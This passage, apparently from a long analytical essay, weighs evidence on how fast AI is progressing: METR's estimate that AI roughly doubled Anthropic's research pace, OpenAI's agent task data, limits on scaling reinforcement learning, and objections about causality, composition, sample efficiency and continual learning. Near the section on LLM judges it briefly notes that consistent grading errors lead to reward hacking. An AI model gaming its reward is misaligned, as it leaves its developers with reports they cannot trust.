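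Epoch had made the corrections in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. But the errors can explain only a little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the rest. Going from 9% to nearly all of the problems in 14 months is strong evidence of progress in mathematics with checkable answers. It is much weaker evidence of progress in choosing which problems are worth solving, which the models were not asked to do.

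### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The premise that AI speeds up its own research has been the hardest to test, because the relevant data belong to the companies. Anthropic let METR see some of its data in 2026, when METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of the models but no payment.

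METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. For the rate of improvement it used AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, which also covers models that the company has not released. It compared the growth of the scores since October 2025 with their growth before. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main results at length and compares them with Anthropic's own earlier estimate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

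| Source of the estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | about 2; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of it, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled, that would mean Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

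Readers can check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers a roadmap (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable motive for secrecy, but it means the public has to rely on METR's judgement instead of the data.

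The redactions matter more because Anthropic's published wording had already been more cautious than its private estimates. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

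The figure of 1.4 for all developers' models is the best argument against a general acceleration. Anthropic's scores may have grown unusually slowly in earlier years, in which case part of the doubling is one company catching up. Naam takes this view of the public record. METR also considered whether Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make the lower figure misleading. Thezvi objects that looking only at public models misses the change, since the acceleration is clearest in models Anthropic keeps for internal use.

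Another explanation is that spending and other inputs grew faster. Naam reports that economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found this accounts for much of the acceleration, though AI's share remains open. That finding can be consistent with METR's result on training compute if the extra money went into staff, data or experiments. If the explanation is right, the speedup would be more expensive to sustain.

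It would also be wrong to halve the four-month doubling time for time horizons to account for a doubled pace. The recent estimates already include models that Anthropic built after October 2025, so this would count much of the acceleration twice.

### What people report about their own productivity

Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure, from interviews and informal Slack polls, was double what staff had reported a few months earlier. If the figure were accurate, the twofold gain in the pace of progress would be surprisingly small.

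There are good reasons to discount it. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People are also bad at judging how these tools affect their own work. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%.

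METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. Programmers had to do some tasks without AI, so they held back the ones they did not want to do that way. AI probably helped a lot with those tasks, so leaving them out would make the measured benefit too small.

A broader survey, METR (2026), gave lower figures than Anthropic's polls. Respondents reported that AI tools had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and their speed by 3 times. Speed could plausibly rise more than value, because people use a fast tool for some jobs they would otherwise have skipped as not worth the time.

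Counting code doesn't rely on engineers' memories, but it doesn't measure how valuable the code is. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that standard economic models still imply that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. His calculation, which some of his METR colleagues disagree with, assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025.

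### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* comes closer to testing agents on ordinary work by estimating the share of its researchers' tasks that agents complete on their own. From March to October 2026, that share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It varied by type of work: 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

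Naam draws a pessimistic conclusion. He calculates an 80% horizon of only about 16 minutes on these tasks, and about 9 minutes in similar data from Google. Forecasters infer horizons 33 and 41 times longer from the Epoch index. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

OpenAI's two bands allow a rough check. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their typical lengths and drawing METR's curve through the two success rates gives:

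| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

These numbers could be far off, because two points always fit such a curve exactly and the 80% values lie well outside the bands. But they suggest that Naam and the believers may both be describing the same data correctly, since OpenAI's agents improved nearly as fast as the benchmark trend at a 50% success rate but hardly improved at 80%. On METR's own tasks the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar, so METR expects higher levels of reliability to follow the same path, but OpenAI's data give some reason to doubt that for real work.

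The level is also lower, with a 50% horizon of about two hours in October, less than a seventh of what Mythos Preview achieved on METR's suite in March. Part of the gap comes from how METR times people. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field may be up to ten times faster than the people METR hired. Correcting for a tenfold difference would shrink his 33-fold gap to about threefold.

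Changes in what researchers delegate could distort these trends in either direction. If people give agents harder or vaguer jobs as they trust them more, success rates understate progress. The Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) mentions this warning from OpenAI. It also reports that OpenAI's version of the Epoch index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's own estimate of 14 since late 2024. That is 17% faster, a much smaller acceleration than METR found at Anthropic. According to the article, OpenAI's specialists still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

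In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day at list prices. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that the increase in activity does not establish that science is moving faster, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people need a long time to correct.

### Work that no program can score

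Nearly all the evidence for rapid progress comes from tasks with automatic scoring. Researchers choose such tasks because they can grade thousands of attempts with little effort, and developers train on similar ones because RL needs a reward. Automatic scoring therefore makes performance on a task easy both to measure and to improve. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR, in its work on Anthropic, recognises it may have overstated the acceleration if the gains are confined to well-specified tasks.

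In its November update, METR included some tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are relevant to the premise about faster research, because a system directing AI research must be able to tell a good experiment from a bad one.

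Someone who expects human-level AI soon can answer that weaker fields are just further behind. METR found similar exponential trends in several other domains, starting from different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If one field's horizon is a thousand times shorter than another's but doubles at the same rate, it is about ten doublings behind. That is a lag of three years and four months if horizons double every four months, and nearly six years if they double every seven.

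The answer assumes that progress in designing evaluations will be as fast as it was in mathematics and programming. In those two fields, developers could train on checkable rewards for most of the period of fastest progress. They have no such reward for designing evaluations, and there are no useful designs so far from which to extrapolate a trend.

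## Whether reinforcement learning keeps adding ability as it is scaled

The rise in test scores since late 2024 came while developers multiplied the computing power they used for RL. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord treats this as a change of method. OpenAI made much of its progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 by scaling up pretraining a million-fold, then turned to RL. Forecasts that extend the recent trends therefore assume that more RL will keep adding ability. Sceptics doubt this because a reward carries very little information, RL may only bring out what the base model can already do, and returns diminish.

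### How much information a reward carries

In pretraining, the network gets a correction at every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but a partly trained network can guess much of what comes next. Ord therefore estimates that each token adds about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining. As a check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights (roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits) by the length of its training text (roughly 10¹³ tokens) and again gets 3.

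A pass-or-fail reward arrives once per attempt. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 50%, the maximum, and 0.08 bits at p = 1%, where failure is hardly news.

Ord considers 10,000 tokens a reasonable length for an attempt by a first-generation reasoning model. He guesses a million for agents working on tasks that take people about an hour and a half.

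| Training on | Tokens | Information | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 10,000 | about 30,000 bits | 3 |
| One attempt, 50% success rate | 10,000 | 1 bit | 0.0001 |
| One attempt, 1% success rate | 10,000 | 0.08 bits | 0.000008 |
| One long agent task, 50% success rate | 1,000,000 | 1 bit | 0.000001 |

Pretraining supplies 30,000 times as much information per token as the 10,000-token attempt does at best, and 3 million times as much as the long agent task.

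Ord points out that these figures are upper limits on what a network could learn. A developer can raise them by giving partial credit. The more serious problem is that the number of bits received is a poor measure of useful learning. DeepSeek's R1 experiment used about 5.3 million attempts. At one bit each, the rewards for correct answers carried at most 0.7 megabytes, yet accuracy on the AIME competition rose fivefold. A bit that shows which of several methods works can be far more useful than one that specifies the exact wording of a website comment.

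In some fields a learner also needs little outside information. AlphaZero started with only the rules of Go, which fit on a page, and worked out how to play well by computation. Mathematics is similar, because the axioms and rules of proof determine which proofs are valid. But computation alone will not reveal how patients respond to a new drug or what a company's customers want. Ord's argument is therefore much stronger for work that depends on facts about the world than for mathematics, where RL has had its clearest successes.

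### New ability or better selection

The small number of bits would make sense if RL mostly selects among things the base model can already do. Researchers test this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a base model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on a single attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%.

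RL can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and RL raises the rate to 90% on one problem but reduces it to zero on the other. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%, while average pass@256 (the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts) falls from 99.4% to 50%.

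Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with their RL-trained versions on six sets of mathematics problems, using the same prompts for both. The RL-trained versions were well ahead when given one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every set. On the Minerva set, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL-trained version did. Tests on programming and on mathematics with pictures gave similar results, although the starting models in those tests had usually already had some fine-tuning.

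A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass every test.

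They then measured how probable the RL-trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found that the base model was already likely to write them. That comparison covered only two problems, so it supports the general claim weakly. The contrast with distillation is more convincing. Training a small model on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions raised its pass@k at every k, so the small model could evidently gain more ability than RL had brought out.

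Pass@256 has limited practical value unless someone can pick out the correct attempt. A manager who receives 256 business plans, one of them excellent, still has to find the excellent one. Raising the success rate on a single attempt from 2% to 90% is a huge gain for most users, even if RL teaches the model no new method. But if RL can only bring single-attempt success closer to what the base model achieves in many attempts, the gains will stop once the two are equal. In these experiments they were still far apart, with single-attempt success more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256 for all six RL algorithms compared.

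### Evidence that RL can extend the range

The models in that study were small by frontier standards and received only short RL training. Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result. Khatri and colleagues describe ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. Its developers reported that this training produced solution strategies beyond those of the base model.

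*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the falling scores at large k after RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it does concentrate the model on a few favoured solutions, which can make it lose rare solutions to other problems. In the paper's runs on a 7-billion-weight model, going from 5 to 20 passes through the training problems raised single-attempt success on two difficult tests from 37.3% to 37.7%, but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

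Chen and colleagues found that ordinary RL made a fair number of problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but the total fell because a larger number of others stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A refined version of this method raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems out of 30. On the other three tests, the gain over the base model was at most 0.4 points.

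So RL doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and the decline that Yue and colleagues measured comes at least partly from the choice of training problems. The evidence that ordinary RL substantially widens that range is much weaker.

Studies of the networks' internals don't settle the matter either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal patterns of activity whose association with reasoning was indistinguishable from zero early in RL and clearly positive by the end. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), RL improved arithmetic by changing the final outputs and did not reshape the internal patterns that represent reasoning errors. Both findings can be true, because RL might build some new patterns and leave others alone. Even if RL does build new patterns, that doesn't prove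 the model can solve new problems.

### Problems the base model never solves

RL can reinforce only what a model does at least occasionally. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that common RL algorithms make no progress if the base model can't generate any correct answer.

But "never" in an experiment usually means never in a few hundred attempts. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. A developer with more computing power can make more attempts. At a success rate of 1%, most groups of eight attempts contain no success, but a group of 512 contains at least one 99.4% of the time and takes 64 times as much computation.

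Cheng and colleagues studied this trade-off in the *IsoCompute Playbook*, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on three small models. The best number of attempts per problem grew with the computing budget and then levelled off. In one series of runs, it stopped rising at 512, though they tested up to 2,048. Extra attempts made the models more reliable on easy problems they could already solve and let them solve more of the hard ones. The levelling off applies to a fixed model and a fixed set of problems, and a developer can change both.

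Practice on easier problems can also make a hard one solvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains this with a "multiplicative barrier", meaning that the chance of completing a long solution is roughly the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a problem has 50 steps, raising the chance of getting each step right from 90% to 99% would raise the chance of completing the solution from about 0.5% to about 60%.

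| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 50 right | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 in 70,000 | 0.4% |
| 95% | 1 in 13 | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 3 in 5 | nearly 100% |

If the model gets each step right 80% of the time, the long problem looks impossible and RL has no success to reinforce. If RL on shorter problems raises that rate to 95%, the model will often solve the long problem at least once in a group of 16 attempts. The base model could already do every step, but in practice it couldn't produce the complete solution. The dispute over "new ability" is therefore partly about whether ability means being able to do each step or being able to solve the whole problem.

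A pretrained model may completely lack some of the steps a task requires. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which RL seemed to teach models to combine skills from pretraining, but notes that it is still unclear how far RL can teach them entirely new skills.

A teacher can supply reasoning steps that a model is missing. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) alternated RL with a little fine-tuning on a teacher model's worked solutions. Each of the three rounds used 20 problems that the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. This raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five small models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Sixty worked solutions contain little text, but they give the network information at every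 token. The laboratory with the world's strongest model has no stronger general model to use as a teacher, so it would need solutions written by people or by specialised models that are ahead in one field.

### Returns to more computing

Even if RL can add new abilities, the price might rise too fast. Khatri and colleagues measured how performance grows with RL computing power and fitted the curve

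R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the share of attempts that succeed, R₀ its starting value and C the computing power used. A is the asymptote, the level that the curve approaches but never passes. C_mid is the midpoint, where training has delivered half of the possible gain, and the exponent B sets how sharply the curve rises around it. The fraction of the possible gain at each point depends only on B and the ratio of C to C_mid:

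| Computing power relative to the midpoint | Gain so far if B = 1 | Gain so far if B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 33% | 20% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 67% | 80% |
| 4 times | 80% | 94% |
| 10 times | 91% | 99% |

In one comparison, the training recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend had a B of about 2. At that value, a developer who has already used ten times the midpoint compute would gain almost nothing from a further tenfold increase on the same run.

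The curve predicted longer runs well. The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, including 100,000 for one run on an 8-billion-weight model. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely matched the second half. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted performance at 45,000. But these forecasts extend to only two or three times the computing used to fit them, while laboratories have been raising RL computing tenfold from one model to the next. The curve also describes performance on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, so it is a weaker guide to other kinds of work.

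A saturating curve looks like direct evidence for a stall, but it holds only for a fixed model and fixed training data. The best recipe had an asymptote of 0.61 on held-out mathematics problems, so the 8-billion-weight model would fail 39% of the time however long it trained. Several changes raised the asymptote:

- More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer took it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison.
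- Longer attempts, of up to 32,000 tokens, slowed early progress but led to a higher final level.
- Larger batches of problems did the same.
- A larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL computing power.

These are fairly ordinary engineering improvements. Someone who expects progress to stall has to argue that developers will run out of them, or that each will cost too much.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare two ways of improving a score, training longer with RL and letting the model write more before it answers. Matching the gain from 100 times more writing typically took 10,000 times more RL computing. Ord then extends the comparison to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining, and outside estimates suggest that matching one step would take about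 1,000 times more computing at answering time. If RL needs twice as many factors of ten as writing more does, matching that step would take a million times more RL computing.

The low information content of rewards can't by itself explain such poor returns. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, a plot of scores against the logarithm of compute would shift to the right but keep its slope. The slope falls only if RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. That could happen if attempts get longer, as they did with R1, because learning each bit of information then takes more tokens.

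Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on RL scaling are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. It is right about the data, which come mostly from charts that OpenAI published for a couple of models. Ord expected further large increases in RL to soon become impractical, but Epoch's capability index kept rising up to September 2026. This counts against an early stall, but it doesn't show that RL scales better than Ord thought, because laboratories also improved pretraining and let their models generate more text, and they don't publish how much each contributed.

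In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of model size rather than RL computing. They gave five models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights simple problems of adjustable length, such as adding a list of numbers. The chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially as the list got longer. The length a model could typically handle grew with the number of weights raised to the power 0.69, from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. Doubling the weights multiplied this length by about 1.6, and increasing it tenfold would take about 28 times as many weights. Larger models used about as many tokens per correct answer as smaller ones.

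Laber and colleagues see these diminishing returns as a possible limit to simple scaling, but a power law has no ceiling. If developers double the size of their models every year, the length still grows exponentially, by 61% a year. Under a power law, progress stalls when the inputs stop growing, whereas a curve like the one for RL flattens even if the inputs keep growing. All five models had learned their reasoning by distillation from R1, so the exponent might differ for models trained directly with RL.

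### From checkable tasks to other work

The RL experiments described so far trained models on problems whose answers a program could check, then tested them on other problems of that kind. Human-level AI would also have to choose research questions, advise clients and judge arguments. Whether RL on mathematics and code improves such work matters more for the forecast than exactly how mathematics scores change as RL is scaled.

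In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suggests that scaling reinforcement learning (RL) mostly won't add general ability. DeepMind's Go program was superhuman at Go but could not play noughts and crosses. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects at once, so earlier models gained abilities that their developers had not aimed for. Ord expects RL to bring fewer such surprises, with deep skill in the fields that laboratories train on and less improvement elsewhere. If he is right, a rising benchmark score is weaker evidence of general ability than it was in the years of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

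Gains from RL often carry over to similar tasks, but not always. Khatri and colleagues found that models which improved on held-out problems from the training collection usually improved on AIME as well. With small batches, however, scores on outside tests stopped rising while scores on the held-out problems kept rising. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, success on the training problems rose from 69% to 77% after the fifth pass, but accuracy on new problems stayed at about 72%. They also attribute part of the early gain from RL to the model learning to present its answer in the expected form. Since gains can fail to carry over from one set of mathematics problems to another, they may not carry over to legal advice. RL on checkable answers did not even make R1's written solutions easy to read.

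The best evidence from 2026 on more distant kinds of work is mixed. Models did badly on the tasks in METR's November tests that depend on judgement, while OpenAI's agents completed a growing share of its researchers' tasks. The OpenAI tasks were real work rather than benchmark items, but many consisted of writing code or running experiments, where a program can check at least part of the result.

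Neither source isolates the effect of RL, because the models also differed in pretraining, demonstrations and tools. A direct test would train one base model with RL only on mathematics and code, then have experts compare research plans or legal opinions it wrote before and after the training, without knowing which were which. A clear improvement would be strong evidence for the optimists, while no improvement would mean developers need a separate source of reward for each such field.

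Laboratories are already building such sources, mainly language models that grade answers against written criteria. A judge with 20 yes-or-no criteria can give up to 20 bits per attempt instead of one, which eases the shortage of information that Ord describes. But the judge makes mistakes. If each verdict were wrong at random 20% of the time, it would carry at most 0.28 bits, and all 20 together about 5.6. Random errors would only slow training, but consistent errors are worse because they lead to reward hacking.

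## Abilities said to be missing from deep learning

A better supply of rewards helps only with abilities that a network can learn. According to an older group of objections, some abilities are out of reach at any scale, because deep learning fits patterns in data and these abilities need something else. Ngo's 2018 post listed several of these abilities. Researchers have since built tests for most of them, and scores have risen a great deal, though a higher score does not always answer the original objection.

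### Cause and effect

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who shaped the modern theory of causal inference, distinguishes three levels of question. Questions about association concern what one observation indicates about another, such as how often patients who take a drug recover. Questions about intervention concern what would happen if somebody acted, such as how many patients would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug. Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened if something had been different, such as whether a patient who took the drug and did not recover would have recovered without it. In *The Book of Why* (2018, with Dana Mackenzie), Pearl placed the machine learning of the time at the level of association.

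An invented example shows the difficulty. Suppose half of all patients are severely ill, and doctors mostly give the drug to those patients.

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get the drug | 80% | 20% |
| Recover with the drug | 50% | 95% |
| Recover without it | 40% | 90% |

The drug helps both groups. Yet only 59% of the patients who take it recover, compared with 80% of the others, because the patients who take it are sicker. A regression on records that leave out severity will predict both figures accurately and make the drug look harmful. More records would only make the misleading figures more precise. If doctors gave the drug to everyone, 72.5% would recover, and if they gave it to nobody, 65% would. Someone who knows each patient's severity z can calculate this from the records:

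P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ_z P(recovery | drug, z) × P(z),

where "do" marks an action instead of an observation. The formula is only right if nothing besides severity affects both the treatment and the recovery, and the records alone can't establish that.

Shpitser had this problem in mind in 2018 when he called deep learning a form of regression, and he conceded that RL can get around it by experiment. An agent that gave the drug at random would break the link between severity and treatment, and it would record 72.5% and 65%. Counterfactuals are harder even for an agent that can experiment, because those two figures could come from either a drug that helps 7.5% of patients and harms nobody or one that helps 30% and harms 22.5%.

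Pretraining is passive, so the network runs no experiments. But text contains the results of other people's experiments, and a network can also learn from text how people experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested a version of this in *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023) by training agents only to imitate an expert that experimented and then used what it had found. The agents could afterwards run useful experiments on causal structures absent from their training data. Richens and Everitt, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024), proved that any agent that performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. Their proof does not show whether training will produce such an agent.

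The objection still applies mostly where experiments are slow or impossible. An agent can test a change to a program thousands of times a day, but a drug trial takes years, and nobody can rerun a country's economy.

### New combinations of familiar parts

Someone who knows what "jump" and "twice" mean understands "jump twice" without having heard it before. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested neural networks for this ability in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018). Their test, SCAN, has about 20,000 commands such as "walk left and jump twice", which the network must translate into a sequence of actions. When the test commands were picked at random, the best network got more than 99% right. When the networks were trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions and tested on commands that needed 24 or more, the best one got 20.8% right. The networks had evidently not learned the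 rule that a person would use.

Two later results address different parts of this. In 2023 Lake and Baroni published a network trained on a long series of small artificial languages, whose words changed meaning from one language to the next. It learned to combine new words about as systematically as people did, but it failed completely on SCAN's longer commands. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues had already dealt with those in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave a pretrained language model 14 examples of how to split a command into shorter ones and translate each in turn, and it got 99.7% of the long commands right. SCAN had been online since 2017, so the model might have seen some of it. But the same model got only about 16% right with ordinary step-by-step examples, so memory is unlikely to explain much of the success. The language model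 could follow a method for combining parts, but in 2022 people still had to supply it.

Apple researchers found in 2025 that reasoning models solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few discs but failed with more. In the puzzle, a player moves discs one at a time between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus presented this result as proof that the models cannot reason reliably beyond the kinds of problem in their training data.

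The failures are weaker evidence than they look, because a tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Suppose a model knows the rule perfectly but slips on one move in a thousand:

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

The table would seem to show reasoning suddenly collapsing, even though the model's understanding is the same in every row. A model that can run code avoids the problem, because a program of a few lines can print all 4,095 moves correctly. But people who need a reliable result care more about the failure than the reason for it. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University study in which robots played a version of the puzzle. A hybrid of neural networks and a conventional planning program succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 34%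 for the best purely neural system. The hybrid also succeeded 78% of the time on a larger tower it had not practised. The researchers supplied the planner. Whether a neural system that writes its own planner should count as purely neural became a practical question in September 2026.

### How much practice people and machines need

A writer for the news site Transformer learned to drive with 50 hours of supervised practice. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to the site's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. At an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, the real miles alone would take about 8 million hours, or 160,000 times the writer's practice.

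That comparison is unfair in two ways. The cars did not need all those miles to become competent, since they carried passengers for many of them. And a 16-year-old has already spent about 93,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move. If those hours count, the gap shrinks from 160,000-fold to about 86-fold.

The gap is larger in language. The organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child takes in fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 250,000 times as much. But some well-known cases of slow learning have improved greatly. The Atari program that Ngo criticised needed about 83 hours of play. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), by Ye, Liu and colleagues, described a system that beat the human reference score in the median game after two hours.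 It learned a model of each game and used it to plan, which took more computation but less play.

Pretraining also makes later learning faster, as childhood does for the driver. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested this on 25 November 2026 with a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine language models got five practice runs per task, in which they could develop strategies and save instructions. They were then tested in rooms with a different layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts and scoring 71 points out of 100. GPT-6 Astra, which is less than three months older, scored 46.

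All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher. Some of these failures may be due to the control software rather than to what the models learned. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's successes at standing bottles upright from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, with no change to the model. But a person would load the dishwasher after five practice runs. Much of that advantage comes from years of using their hands.

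### Learning on the job

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so it doesn't improve over months the way a new employee does by remembering corrections and picking up how the office works. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025) that this is a major obstacle to using the models in place of staff. He compared working with them to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each play once, make a mistake and leave. The teacher writes instructions for the next student, who has never touched the instrument, but no student learns to play this way, however good the instructions are.

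Several prominent researchers agree that continual learning is missing but draw different conclusions from this. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gives it as one reason he thinks human-level AI is about a decade away. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also lists it among the missing abilities and has said that one or two more big breakthroughs may be needed. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL, told Patel in 2025 that language models have no goal in the outside world, so in normal use they get no signal of whether an action was right. This criticism applies to building on imitation of human text and not to RL, which Sutton wants to use from the start.

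A model could keep learning if its training continued while it worked, but new training tends to damage old skills. The same weights serve many tasks, so an update that lowers the error on a new task can raise it on others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A company that serves millions of customers from one set of weights also has a practical reason not to let each customer's work change them.

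So developers mostly rely on notes and long contexts. An employee who reads or hears 150 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year takes in 18 million words, or about 24 million tokens. A context of a million tokens could hold about two weeks of that in full, and someone or something has to choose what to keep from the rest. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences, but much worse for skills that people cannot easily put into words, as in Patel's example.

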